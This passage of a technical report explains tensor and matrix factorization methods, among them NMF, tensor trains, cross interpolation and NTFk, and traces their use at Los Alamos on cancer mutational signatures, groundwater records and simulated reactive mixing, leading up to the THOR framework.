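# Tensor factorization research at Los Alamos and the THOR framework

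## Tensors, factorizations and the cost of many dimensions

THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation) is a computing framework from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Its 2025 version evaluates the configurational integral of some crystals. This integral is a sum over all possible positions of the atoms, and it determines the material's thermodynamic properties. THOR evaluates it by factorization, which means writing an enormous array of numbers as a combination of small arrays. Boian Alexandrov's group, which developed THOR, had already spent more than a decade factorizing arrays for other purposes.

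### Arrays, rank and the curse of dimensionality

In numerical work, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, each a whole number that gives a position along one side of the array. A list has one index, a matrix has two (row and column), and daily readings of twenty chemicals at fifty wells form a tensor with three (day, chemical and well). Geometers and physicists often also use the word to specify how quantities transform when coordinates change, but that does not matter here. Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, means by a tensor "only an array with d indices". The entries found by varying one index while the others stay fixed form a fiber, the counterpart of a row or column.

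In a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind to store, every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in a multiplication table. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, then five columns and five rows, 10,000 numbers in all, reproduce it exactly. Recorded data contain noise and almost never have an exact low rank, so in practice one looks for a low-rank matrix that comes close. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard routine of linear algebra, finds the closest matrix of any chosen rank, as measured by the sum of squared errors.

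In this report, "rank" measures how far an array can be compressed, not how many indices it has. Quantum physicists often use the word in the second sense and call a tensor with three indices a "rank-3 tensor", a usage that Cichocki, Lee and colleagues (2016) list in the glossary of *Low-Rank Tensor Networks for Dimensionality Reduction and Large-Scale Optimization Problems*.

Arrays become unmanageable as the number of indices grows. A grid with n points along each of d axes has nᵈ points, and a calculation may need a function's value at every one. With 100 points per axis, a function of one variable needs 100 values, a function of two needs 10,000, and a function of ten needs 10²⁰. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Truong, Nebgen and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind THOR, gives the example of an integral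 over 100 variables with 100 points each. It requires 10²⁰⁰ evaluations, which would take a computer performing 10¹² operations a second some 10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps little, because at 100 points per axis a thousandfold gain in speed allows only one and a half more variables. *Parallel cross interpolation for high–precision calculation of high–dimensional integrals* (Dolgov and Savostyanov, 2019) puts the practical limit of the plain grid at roughly ten variables.

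The usual way to avoid a grid is Monte Carlo integration, which averages the function over randomly chosen points. It converges slowly because the error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of points, so each further correct digit requires a hundred times as many evaluations.

### Reading data with non-negative factors

Factorization can help an analyst find out what an existing array contains. It can also help a physicist compute a sum or solution that depends on every entry of an array too large to write out, given only a formula for the entries. These two tasks call for different kinds of factors. The Los Alamos group began with data analysis and later took up the large calculations.

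For data the basic tool is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Let X be a table with p rows and n columns and no negative entries. NMF looks for a matrix W with p rows and k columns, and a matrix H with k rows and n columns, also without negative entries, such that

X ≈ WH.

For a single entry, this means X(i, j) ≈ W(i, 1)H(1, j) + … + W(i, k)H(k, j). Each column of W is a latent feature, a hidden component that many columns of X may share, and each column of H lists how much of each feature the matching column of X contains. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gives an example from aerial imaging in which each column of X records the light that one pixel reflects at 100 to 200 wavelengths. If 30 percent of a pixel is grass and 70 percent is road, its spectrum is 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times the spectrum of road. The analyst starts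 without knowing the materials or their proportions, and the factorization yields the spectra in W and the proportions in H.

The columns of W are easy to interpret because the factors contain no negative numbers. The SVD fits the data at least as closely with the same number of components, but its factors contain both signs, so one component may be there mainly to cancel part of another. No one could observe a spectrum with negative brightness or a topic in which a word occurs a negative number of times. When every factor is non-negative, components can only add up, and a feature can contribute only what is present in the data columns that use it. The factors also tend to contain many zeros, which makes each feature local. Gillis shows this with 2,429 small photographs of faces, where the 49 features include eyes, noses, mustaches and lips.

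This readability has a price. Finding the best non-negative factors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Programs therefore start from a guess, improve W while H stays fixed, improve H while W stays fixed, and repeat until the changes die out. Two starting guesses can lead to two answers. Even an exact factorization need not be unique, as a small table from Gillis demonstrates:

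```
0  1  1  1
1  0  1  1
1  1  0  1
```

If the rows are words and the columns are documents, one exact factorization has three topics of two words each, and the fourth document draws on all three with weight one half. Another exact factorization makes each word its own topic. Because both are exact, analysts have to choose between them by imposing further conditions, such as a preference for zeros, or by relying on what they know of the subject. They must also choose k, the number of features, which Gillis calls "rather tricky". The Los Alamos group's first contribution to the field was a procedure for choosing k.

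Data with three or more indices also have non-negative factorizations. The most direct one, the canonical decomposition, is also a sum of k simple terms, but each term is a product of one list per index instead of one column and one row.

### Compressing a calculation with tensor trains

The canonical decomposition can compress a function of many variables to dnr numbers, where r is the number of terms, but Oseledets explains why it is hard to use in numerical work. Finding the smallest sufficient number of terms is NP-hard, a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may not exist, and the available algorithms can get stuck even where a good approximation does exist. The older Tucker format is stable, but it needs a central array of rᵈ numbers, so storage again grows exponentially with d.

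A tensor train (TT) is stable and avoids the exponential. It gives each index a core, a small array with three indices, and links the cores in a chain. For a tensor with ten indices the formula is

A(i₁, i₂, …, i₁₀) ≈ G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) ⋯ G₁₀(i₁₀).

Here G₃(i₃), for instance, is the small matrix that the third core holds for the value i₃. Each entry of the tensor is the product of ten such matrices, one from each core. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is a single number. Each matrix must have as many columns as the next one has rows, and this shared size is the TT rank of the link between the two cores.

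A product of ten functions, one for each variable, has TT rank 1 at every link, because each matrix is a single number. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ needs rank 2. It can be written as the row (x₁, 1), times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (x₂, 1), times the column (1, x₃). The row times the matrix gives (x₁ + x₂, 1), and multiplying this by the column gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Each link passes on two numbers, the running total and a 1 used to add the next term, so rank 2 is enough for a sum of any length.

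In general, the TT rank at a link measures how strongly the variables on its two sides depend on each other. Oseledets made this exact using a huge matrix, called an unfolding, with a row for every combination of the indices to the left of the link and a column for every combination of those to the right. The rank of this matrix is the smallest TT rank the link can have. Ordinary matrix routines can therefore build a tensor train link by link. For a tensor with d indices, the error is at most √(d − 1) times that of the best train with the same ranks, which is a factor of three for ten indices.

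If each of the d indices takes n values and every link has rank r, an inner core holds nr² numbers and an end core holds nr, so the whole train holds (d − 2)nr² + 2nr. The full tensor with ten indices and 100 values for each has 10²⁰ entries, which would fill 800 million terabytes at eight bytes per entry. At TT rank 5, the train holds 8 × 100 × 25 + 2 × 100 × 5 = 21,000 numbers, which take up less space than an ordinary photograph. At a fixed rank, the train's storage grows linearly with the number of indices, rather than exponentially as the full tensor's does. It also grows roughly with the square of the rank, so the same train at rank 500 would hold about 200 million numbers.

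Programs can calculate with the cores directly. To add up all 10²⁰ entries, a program adds the 100 matrices within each core and multiplies the ten results. A numerical integral is a sum of this kind, with a weight for every grid point, so the train replaces one integral over ten variables with ten sums over one variable each. THOR applies this step to the configurational integral, which has three variables per atom. Adding two trains, or multiplying one by a matrix, generally raises the ranks. Programs then lower them by discarding the least important components, a step called rounding because it resembles dropping the last digits of a decimal number.

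The quantized tensor train (QTT) extends the idea to a single long axis. If the axis has 2⁴⁰ points, about a trillion, each point's position can be written as forty binary digits, and each digit can be treated as an index with two values. The list of values at these points becomes a tensor with forty indices, and at rank 5 its train holds fewer than 2 × 40 × 25 = 2,000 numbers. The leading digits locate a point coarsely and the last ones finely, so the ranks now measure how strongly different length scales depend on each other. The lecture notes *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (Waintal, Huang and Groth, 2026) derive the ranks of some familiar functions. An exponential has rank 1, a sine wave has rank 2, and a polynomial of degree p has rank at most p + 1. The sum of two cosines has rank 4 even if their wavelengths differ by orders of magnitude, which makes the format attractive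 for problems with both very fine and very coarse structure. For such functions, doubling the resolution adds one small core. *An Isogeometric Collocation Solver Based on the Quantized Tensor Train Representation* (2026) derives the saving only for ranks that stay bounded as the grid grows. The rank of a train with forty binary digits can reach about a million, according to the formula in *A practical investigation on time integration in the quantized tensor train* (2026).

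### Rebuilding an array from a few of its entries

To build a train with the SVD one needs the full tensor, which is precisely what nobody can store. Cross interpolation needs only a small part of it. The principle is visible in a matrix with three rows and three columns:

```
 3   5   2
 6  10   4
12  20   8
```

This matrix has rank one, so the five entries in its middle row and middle column, which cross at 10, determine all the others. Each remaining entry equals the known entry in its row times the known entry in its column, divided by the crossing entry. The bottom left corner is 20 × 6 / 10 = 12, and the top right corner is 5 × 4 / 10 = 2. In a rank-one matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the 1,999 entries in one row and one column determine all one million, provided the crossing entry is not zero.

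For a matrix of rank r one takes r rows and r columns. The entries where they cross form a square block B, and multiplication by the inverse of B takes the place of the division:

A ≈ C B⁻¹ R,

where C contains the chosen columns and R the chosen rows. Waintal and colleagues prove that the formula is exact if A has rank r and B has an inverse. If the rank of A is higher, the formula still reproduces the chosen rows and columns, hence the word interpolation. Elsewhere, Dolgov and Savostyanov warn, the error can be arbitrarily large, because the formula contains no information about the entries left out. If the bottom right entry in the example were 80, the rebuilt matrix would still have an 8 there, and none of the five known entries would betray the mistake.

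The choice of rows and columns therefore matters a great deal. The maximum-volume rule picks those whose crossing block has the largest determinant in absolute value. For rank one, the determinant is just the crossing entry, so the rule selects the largest entry of the matrix, 20 in the example. A tiny crossing entry would be a bad choice because dividing by it magnifies every small departure from exact rank one. For bigger blocks, a large determinant is a sign that the chosen rows and columns are independent. Savostyanov, in *Quasioptimality of maximum-volume cross interpolation of tensors* (2013), proved that the rule is also nearly optimal for tensors, with an error that exceeds the best possible one by a factor that does not grow exponentially with the number of indices.

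No practical program follows the rule exactly. Finding the block of largest volume is NP-hard, and *Learning Feynman Diagrams with Tensor Trains* (2022) points out that the number of candidate blocks is exponentially large, too many to try. Programs search greedily instead. Dolgov and Savostyanov's version draws a random sample of entries and picks the one where the current approximation has the largest error. It then moves to the largest error in that entry's column, then to the largest in that new entry's row, and so on, until it finds an entry whose error is the largest in both its row and its column or reaches its computing limit. It adds the row and column through this entry to the cross and searches again. This often works very well, but it is a heuristic, as its designers say. The program never evaluates most of the array, so no one can guarantee its accuracy in general, and it can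 miss a narrow peak that lies between the sampled fibers. Truong and colleagues met this problem in the configurational integral, and their method is largely a way around it.

TT-cross interpolation extends the procedure to tensors. It separates the first index from the others, chooses a cross in the resulting matrix, and moves to the next index, evaluating the function only along fibers. By the count in Savostyanov's paper, the train with ten indices, 100 values each and rank 5 depends on 20,775 of the original 10²⁰ entries. An actual search evaluates more entries because it also tries candidates that it rejects.

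Waintal and colleagues measure the gain on a ten-variable integral with a rapidly oscillating integrand. Monte Carlo handles such integrals badly because large positive and negative contributions almost cancel. A full grid with 21 points per axis would take more than 10¹³ evaluations. Cross interpolation reached about eight correct digits with a few million evaluations. The notes describe the method as a learning algorithm because it selects which data to request, although it does not use the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

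### Low rank is a property of the problem

All of this fails if the ranks are high, and no algorithm can make them low. For the tensor with ten indices, the unfolding at the middle link has 10¹⁰ rows and 10¹⁰ columns. If the entries were unrelated random numbers, the rank there would be 10¹⁰, and the fifth core alone would hold 10²⁰ numbers, as many as the original tensor. Most possible tensors have ranks too high to compress. Tensor trains are useful because many arrays in physics have much lower ranks, for instance when each part of a system interacts mainly with its neighbors, or when a function is smooth enough to resemble a polynomial.

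Often nobody can tell in advance whether the ranks will stay low. Users run the program, let the ranks rise until the estimated error falls below a threshold, and give up if the ranks keep climbing. Waintal and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about these methods, restrict cross interpolation to problems in which the coupling between indices is limited. They count describing geometrical shapes among the hardest open questions for QTT, because even a sphere does not have low rank in the simple layouts.

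The rank also depends on how the problem is written, above all on the order of the indices. For example, the Fourier transform, which converts a signal in time into its frequencies, has a rank of about 15 at full machine precision when it is written as a quantized tensor train with the binary digits of frequency in the opposite order to those of time. If both run in the same order, the rank is no longer low. Using tensor trains well therefore depends partly on choosing suitable coordinates, and a claim to have beaten the curse of dimensionality applies only to problems whose ranks are known to be small.

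### Where the methods came from

None of these factorizations originated at Los Alamos. Gillis traces NMF to a 1994 paper by Paatero and Tapper. Ivan Oseledets, then at the Institute of Numerical Mathematics of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, developed the tensor train in its present mathematical form, and he developed TT-cross with Eugene Tyrtyshnikov. In his 2010 slides, *Tensor trains, TT and QTT formats*, Oseledets recalls that Tyrtyshnikov's group had studied the approximation of large matrices for many years before asking whether the SVD could be generalized to more indices.

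According to *TT-GMRES*, a paper on solving linear equations in the tensor-train format, Hackbusch and Kühn, and later Grasedyck, arrived in 2009 at tree-shaped schemes slightly different from the one that Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov proposed. Oseledets then found that the tree could be rewritten as a chain of matrix products, the tensor train. His paper on it spent more than two years in review, as he remarked in a note headed *Tensor-Train decomposition paper finally published!* (2011), so a paper that builds on it, Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov's *TT-cross approximation for multidimensional arrays* (2010), came out first. *TT-cross approximation* gives an interpolation formula for tensors. The number of entries the formula needs grows only in proportion to the number of indices, and it recovers a tensor exactly if all the unfoldings have low rank. The paper's tests included integrals over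 100 to 4,000 variables.

Physicists used the same chain even earlier and called it a matrix product state. They applied it to quantum systems of many interacting particles, where each particle adds an index and the full array soon becomes too large to store. Oseledets acknowledged the equivalence in 2011, and Waintal and colleagues, writing from the physics side, say that the mathematical literature "renamed" the older object. Truong and colleagues cite Oseledets for the tensor train and Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov for the cross. Their own work addresses which rows and columns to choose when the array comes from the atoms of a crystal.

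## Counting hidden signals in cancer genomes and groundwater, 2013–2018

The number of latent features, k, must be chosen before running NMF. If k is too small, separate features merge into one, and if it is too large, some features describe only noise. The quality of the fit cannot determine k, because the best possible fit never gets worse as k grows. With as many features as columns, W can simply be a copy of the data. The Los Alamos group instead uses instability to tell when k is too large, because superfluous features change when the data change slightly. This idea came to the group from cancer research.

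### Signatures in mutated DNA

Ludmil Alexandrov developed the method as a doctoral student in Mike Stratton's laboratory at the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute in England. He is a different person from Boian Alexandrov, who leads the Los Alamos work and did not co-author either of the two main papers, both from 2013. In an essay for *Science*, Ludmil Alexandrov (2015) recalls formulating the mathematical model, building a program around an existing NMF algorithm by Lee and Seung, and applying it to thousands of tumors. By the time of the essay he was a fellow in the theoretical biology group at Los Alamos, where his postdoctoral training lasted until August 2017, according to UC San Diego's *Ludmil Alexandrov*. He is now a professor in San Diego.

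A cancer cell carries the mutations its ancestors have accumulated since the fertilized egg. Tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and faulty DNA repair each cause some kinds of mutation more often than others. The characteristic mix that one such process produces is called a mutational signature. Most of the mutations have no effect on the tumor's growth, so natural selection has hardly distorted the mix.

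In *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (2013), Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues put this record into a table with one column per genome and one row per type of mutation. There are six ways to replace one DNA letter with another, if a change and the matching change on the opposite strand count as one. The letter on each side of the mutation can be any of four, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types. Each column of W is a signature, a list of 96 probabilities that add up to one, and H holds the number of mutations that each signature contributed to each genome.

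One genome is not enough to separate the signatures. In an example from the paper, three processes contribute 1,000, 1,500 and 750 mutations to a single tumor, and the combined pattern doesn't resemble any of the three signatures. Having many genomes makes separation possible because the proportions differ from tumor to tumor. In the paper's analogy, several microphones at a party record the same conversations, each at different volumes. Engineers call this kind of problem blind source separation.

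### How NMFk tests a value of k

The 2013 papers do not use the name NMFk. *A Neural Network for Determination of Latent Dimensionality in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nebgen, Vangara and colleagues, 2020), a Los Alamos paper with Boian Alexandrov as its last author, traces the NMFk procedure to the first of the 2013 papers and to two later papers from the laboratory.

1. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the table. In the cancer version it redraws each genome's mutations at random, in proportion to the observed counts, and keeps the genome's total fixed. The Los Alamos version perturbs the entries with uniform random noise.
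2. It factorizes every copy with the same k, each time from a new random start. The cancer data usually needed 400 to 500 of these runs.
3. It pools the columns of W from all the runs and sorts them into k clusters of similar columns. The distance between two columns is one minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for columns of the same shape and 1 for columns with no row in common.
4. It scores how tight and well separated the clusters are, and measures how closely the factors reproduce the data.
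5. It repeats all this for every candidate k. The analyst looks for the largest k that still gives tight clusters and a small error.

The score in step 4 is the silhouette, an older statistic from cluster analysis. For column i it is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)},

where a(i) is the average distance from column i to the other columns in its own cluster, and b(i) is the average distance to the columns of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 if the column sits firmly in its cluster and negative if it would fit better in another.

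A small example shows what happens when k is too high. Suppose that two processes produced a table with four rows. One always adds equal amounts to rows 1 and 2, and the other adds equal amounts to rows 3 and 4. At k = 2, every perturbed copy gives nearly the same two columns. At k = 3 there is a column to spare, and the program can fit some of the noise by splitting one of the true features in two. Which of them it splits depends on the noise, so two copies might give these columns:

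```
         copy 1              copy 2
row 1    1    0    0         0.5  0    0
row 2    0    1    0         0.5  0    0
row 3    0    0    0.5       0    1    0
row 4    0    0    0.5       0    0    1
```

The first columns of the two copies overlap and form a cluster, at a distance of 0.29. The last column of copy 1 pairs equally well with the middle column of copy 2. The two leftover columns have to form the third cluster, although they share no row and are at a distance of 1, so a is 1 for each. For the leftover column of copy 1, the nearest other cluster is the pair of first columns, at distances of 1 and 0.29. Their average, b, is 0.65, which gives a silhouette of (0.65 − 1)/1 = −0.35. The other leftover column has the same score, while the two good clusters average 0.63. At k = 2 all the scores would be close to 1. The error does not reveal this problem, because three columns fit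 each copy at least as well as two.

Alexandrov and his coauthors tested the procedure on 100 artificial genomes, made by mixing ten signatures and adding noise. The clusters were stable for every k from two to ten. The error fell steeply up to ten and then stopped falling, so the procedure gave the right number, and the signatures it extracted were almost identical to the true ones. In further simulations, about 100 genomes were enough to find 15 signatures, but 20 signatures required at least 200, and a signature responsible for less than 5 percent of the mutations was hard to find.

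### From 21 tumors to a catalog

The larger survey, *Signatures of mutational processes in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013), appeared later the same year. It covered 4,938,362 mutations from 7,042 tumors of 30 types. Only 507 of the tumors had whole genome sequences, and the data for the rest covered the exome, the roughly 1 percent of the genome that codes for proteins. The program extracted signatures from each cancer type separately, and the researchers merged similar ones across types, partly by hand.

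This left 27 patterns. The team then checked whether the underlying mutations were genuine by resequencing samples where possible and otherwise inspecting the raw data. Twenty-one signatures passed, counting two near-identical versions of one signature as one. Three failed, and the team lacked the samples or data to test the other two.

Evidence not used in the factorization made the cause of some signatures clear. One signature contributed more mutations to the tumors of smokers and had the features of damage by tobacco chemicals. Another appeared in melanoma and matched the known effects of ultraviolet light. A third contributed many mutations to almost all tumors with defects in BRCA1 or BRCA2, two genes that help repair broken DNA. In most cancer types, a fourth contributed more mutations the older the patient was, which suggests a process that runs at a steady rate throughout life.

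By 2015 the list had grown to 30 signatures. Ludmil Alexandrov's table in *Science* lists a proposed cause for 16 of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in its magazine that the 30 signatures were based on 12,023 samples from 40 cancers, with more than 8 million mutations.

### Pressure records from wells

The procedure is not specific to DNA, and in 2014 Boian Alexandrov and Velimir Vesselinov, also of Los Alamos, applied it to groundwater. They named it NMFk in their paper in *Water Resources Research*. The water level in a monitoring well reflects the sum of several effects, including weather-related changes in air pressure and the drop caused by pumping at a nearby supply well.

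For groundwater, each column of X is the record from one well, each column of W shows how one source varies over time, and H gives the strength of each source at each well. Alexandrov and Vesselinov separated the effect of barometric pressure from that of water-supply pumping using only records from the Los Alamos site, without a model of the rock or a list of possible causes. Groundwater is a convenient test of the method because barometers and pumping logs record the suspected causes independently, whereas few of the cancer signatures can be checked so directly.

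Plain NMF assumes that a source affects all the wells at the same moment, with only its strength varying from well to well. Real disturbances take time to travel and change shape on the way. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary of a patent and two publications, describes extensions that build in time delays and Green's functions, which give a medium's response to a disturbance at a single point. The program still finds the number of sources by repeated trials and clustering, but it discards trials that fail certain criteria before clustering the rest.

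### A neural network that reads the scores

Someone still had to look at the curves of silhouette and error and decide where k lay. Nebgen and his coauthors tried to automate this last step in 2020. As their measure of fit they used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), in the form

AIC = 2k + N ln(O/N),

where N is the number of entries in X and O is the relative error. A lower value is supposed to mean a better compromise between fit and simplicity. They found that neither obvious rule was reliable: the right k was not always the one with the lowest AIC, nor the largest one with perfect silhouettes. The formula itself suggests a reason for the trouble with AIC. In a table with a million entries, one more feature costs 2 points, while a drop of 1 percent in the error gains about 10,000.

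The team therefore generated 58,660 artificial matrices with known k. The columns of W were bell curves with random centers and widths, two of them deliberately similar, and the noise was 5, 10 or 20 percent. NMFk factorized each matrix for every k from 1 to 36 and recorded the AIC and the minimum and average silhouettes. The team then trained a small three-layer neural network on these numbers, in windows of seven consecutive values of k, to predict where in the window the true k lay or, if it lay outside, whether it was higher or lower. To get a single answer for a new matrix, the program slides the window along the range of k and combines the predictions by vote. A predicted position gives five votes to that k, and a prediction of "higher" or "lower" gives one vote to every k on that side.

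On 9,969 new matrices of the same kind, the network found the right k in more than 95 percent of cases and was off by at most one in more than 99 percent. On a smaller set with no more than 16 features, its success rate was above 99 percent. Automatic relevance determination (ARD), an established method that switches off unneeded features during the factorization, succeeded on 71 percent of that set, and an older stability test succeeded on 19 percent. The comparison favors the network because it had trained on tens of thousands of matrices from the same generator.

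Results on data from elsewhere were more mixed. For a standard set of stick figures with four limbs in four positions each, the network correctly chose 16. For the face photographs that Gillis factorized into 49 features, it chose 13, based on a single window that gave an exact position, while ARD had found 12. For 60,000 handwritten digits it tentatively chose 15, although the silhouettes indicated 10 and other researchers had reported 46 as the best value for their own purpose. The AIC for the digits fell across the whole range, and the network never found an exact position. Nebgen and colleagues concede that no method can solve the problem for all data and that theirs does not replace human analysis.

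Collections of face or digit images probably have no true k, because the images weren't made by adding together a fixed number of parts. The useful number depends on what the features are for. A definite set of causes did produce the well records and mutation counts, so k has a true value for those data.

### What a stable feature is evidence for

Even when the data have real causes, the number of signatures found depends on the analyst's choices. Ludmil Alexandrov first tried the method on 21 breast cancers, and *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* (2012) reported five signatures. The first 2013 paper analyzed the same genomes with added resampling and a new selection rule, and found four. The missing signature resembled one of the others and had mostly merged with it. When the researchers distinguished 1,536 types of mutation instead of 96 in the same tumors,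 by taking two letters on either side into account, only three signatures were reproducible, because each type had fewer mutations and the resampled copies varied more. The procedure counts the features that a given amount of data can separate, and there may be fewer of these than there are causes.

No theorem establishes how high a silhouette score must be to justify a choice of k. In *Matrix Factorization for Inferring Associations and Missing Links*, Barron, Eren and colleagues (2025), including Boian Alexandrov of the Los Alamos group, still call this choice heuristic and list it as an open problem.

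Non-uniqueness, which Gillis's small table demonstrated, is a separate difficulty. Random starts give some protection, because if the runs reach different solutions, the clusters loosen and the silhouettes fall. But an algorithm may also reach the same solution every time, which makes the clusters tight even though another solution would fit equally well, so a high silhouette can reflect the algorithm as much as the data.

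Stability also cannot show that a feature has a single physical cause, as Alexandrov and colleagues note in their first 2013 paper. Tobacco smoke contains about 60 chemicals that damage DNA. If a group of smokers all use the same brand, the proportions of these chemicals never vary, so the method will extract one signature for the whole mixture. A consistent sequencing error also looks like a mutational process. This is why the survey of 7,042 tumors checked its patterns against the raw mutations. The three patterns that failed this check had already passed the stability test.

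The best evidence for the method comes from synthetic genomes, whose true signatures are known. In *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* (2022), Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues, including both Alexandrovs, compared their own program with 13 others on more than 60,000 such genomes. SigProfilerExtractor uses a modified form of NMFk to select k. They scored each program by combining the share of its signatures that were real with the share of the real signatures that it found; a perfect score is 1. In the hardest noise-free cases, with 25 or more signatures, SigProfilerExtractor scored about 0.90 and all the others below 0.80. Giving it the correct k made almost no difference, which directly supports its way of choosing k.

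The programs differed more when noise was added. With 30 true signatures and 10 percent noise, a rival program that uses ARD reported an average of 96 signatures. SigProfilerExtractor found about 22, with only three false ones across 20 repetitions of the test. It is more likely to miss a real signature than to report a false one. On synthetic exomes, which contain far fewer mutations, its score fell to just over 0.60, which was still the highest.

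The developers ran these tests themselves, but they included signatures from the rival program and random signatures, and their program did better on every kind. A more serious limit is that synthetic genomes are built as sums of signatures, so the benchmark can show that the method works when that model holds, but not that the model holds in real tumors. Islam and colleagues think it does for most small mutations but probably not for larger changes, such as most gains and losses of whole stretches of DNA. They also mention that in tumors that have lost two DNA-correcting mechanisms at once, the combined pattern is not the sum of the separate ones.

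The same team applied the program to 23,827 real tumors and found four new signatures. One, from bladder cancers, was nine times as strong in people who had smoked as in those who never had. An almost identical signature appeared in samples of healthy bladder lining, where it was three times as strong in smokers. Another of the four appeared only in a set of liver cancers, and the team listed it as a possible artifact because no other data confirmed it.

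The catalog of signatures, now part of the public COSMIC database, had more than 100 entries by 2022. *MSA* (2021), a paper on measuring signatures in individual tumors, reports that most of the roughly 100 then known had no established cause, and that SBS5 and SBS40 are hard to tell apart because both are nearly flat. The total depends partly on the convention for how similar two patterns must be to be treated as the same signature. In an example from *Computational tools to detect signatures of mutational processes in DNA from tumours* (2019), a pattern from lung cancers matches a known signature if the required similarity is 0.75 but counts as a new one if it is 0.80.

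Cancer researchers still use the method. *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting* (October 2026) describes signature analysis as a central approach in cancer genomics. The paper is about refitting, in which a program estimates how much each signature in a catalog contributed to a given tumor. Refitting does not require choosing k, but it carries over any mistakes in the catalog.

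## From matrices to very large tensors: SmartTensors, 2019–2023

Mutation counts and well records fit into tables, but most scientific data have more than two indices. In the 2021 slides *SmartTensors*, Vesselinov counts five for a typical set of observations: three for position, one for time and one for the quantity measured. Repeating a simulation with different settings adds an index for each setting that changes.

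NMF can handle such data only after an analyst flattens them into a table, for instance by writing each frame of a film as one long column. The factorization then cannot use the fact that certain pixels share a row or column of the picture. For frames of 81 by 81 pixels, it also has to fit 6,561 numbers for every spatial feature, whereas a factorization that treats the two directions separately needs only 81 for each pattern along either direction. By 2018 the Los Alamos researchers were factorizing the full arrays and testing the results for stability much as in NMFk.

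### The Tucker and CP formats

Vesselinov, Mudunuru and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning Based on Non-Negative Tensor Factorization for Analyzing Reactive-Mixing*, called this method NTFk. They used the Tucker format, which for an array with three indices is

X(i, j, l) ≈ Σ G(p, q, r) W(i, p) H(j, q) V(l, r),

where the sum runs over all values of p, q and r. If the indices stand for time and two directions in space, the columns of W are features in time, and those of H and V are features along each direction. The small core array G holds a weight for every combination of three features. As in NMF, no entry is negative.

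The number of features can differ between indices. In an example from Vesselinov's slides, a 50 × 50 × 50 tensor represents swimmers in lanes over time, with ones for the swimmers and zeros elsewhere. The factorization reduces it to a 6 × 44 × 48 core, corresponding to six groups of swimmers, 44 occupied lanes and 48 non-empty time frames.

The CP (canonical polyadic) format, also called the canonical decomposition, is the sum of k simple terms. It is a Tucker format whose core is zero except where p = q = r, so each feature in time goes with exactly one feature in each direction. The Tucker format also allows one process to produce several spatial patterns, which is useful for fluids.

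NTFk chooses the number of features by clustering the results of repeated runs, as NMFk does. In the 2018 study, however, the runs differed only in their starting guesses. Tight clusters showed that the algorithm kept returning to the same answer, but not that the answer would hold if the data changed slightly. The team applied the test only to the features in time.

### Fluids that react as they mix

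Engineers can clean contaminated groundwater by injecting a chemical that reacts with the contaminant. The reaction cannot go faster than the two liquids mix, and mixing depends on several mechanisms at once. Vesselinov and his coauthors wanted to separate these mechanisms in simulated data.

In the simulations, substance A fills the left half of a square box and substance B the right half. Wherever the two meet, they immediately form product C. Three mechanisms bring them together. Longitudinal dispersion spreads them along the streamlines of a pattern of vortices, transverse dispersion spreads them across the streamlines, and molecular diffusion spreads them equally in all directions. The vortices only determine how strong the dispersion is at each point and in each direction, and the model has no current carrying the liquid along.

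The team ran more than 2,000 simulations, varying the ratio of longitudinal to transverse dispersion, the molecular diffusivity, and the size, asymmetry and switching time of the vortices. Each run produced an array of concentrations at 1,000 moments on an 81 × 81 grid.

The team used NTFk to factorize two sums of concentrations, A + C and B + C, rather than the concentration of C itself. The reaction uses up one unit of A and one of B for every unit of C it produces, so it changes neither sum, and each sum obeys an ordinary diffusion equation. A and B cannot coexist at the same point, so the smaller of the two sums at each point equals the concentration of C.

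In most cases the procedure found three features in time. T1 rises sharply at the start and usually fades. The team attributed it to longitudinal dispersion, the fastest of the three mechanisms, and the slower T2 to transverse dispersion. T3 grows roughly with the square root of time, as expected for molecular diffusion.

They checked this reading on a sample run, where the features added up to nearly the same concentrations as the full simulation. The errors at three moments were between 1.3 and 2.0. If these figures combine all 6,561 grid points, which seems likely given their size, the typical error at one point was about 0.02, and the highest possible concentration is 0.5. The features also changed with the settings as expected. Higher molecular diffusivity strengthened T3 at late times, and a smaller difference between longitudinal and transverse dispersion made T1 and T2 less important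 later in the run.

As a harder test, the team extended the features past time 1, where the data ended, and compared the resulting predictions with new simulations. The predictions agreed well with the simulations for nearly symmetric vortices, with errors of 2.1 at time 1.1 and 2.7 at time 1.2. They were too high for the most asymmetric vortices, because the extended features kept rising while the amount of product levelled off.

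NTFk found two features instead of three when the vortices were largest, because longitudinal and transverse dispersion had merged into one. With the most asymmetric vortices it found four, and the team attributed the extra feature to the walls of the box.

Unlike cancer researchers, Vesselinov and his coauthors could adjust each mechanism and watch the features change. But three is not the true number of features in the sense that ten was for the synthetic genomes. The dispersion formula adds the three mechanisms together, but the concentrations they produce together are not the sum of what each would produce alone. T1, T2 and T3 are probably best understood as stages in which one mechanism dominates, and the team needed to know the physics to name them.

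### A tensor train without negative numbers

The group turned to tensor trains for arrays with many indices, where the Tucker core becomes too large. Tensor trains are usually built with the SVD, which gives cores with both positive and negative entries, making them hard to interpret as features.

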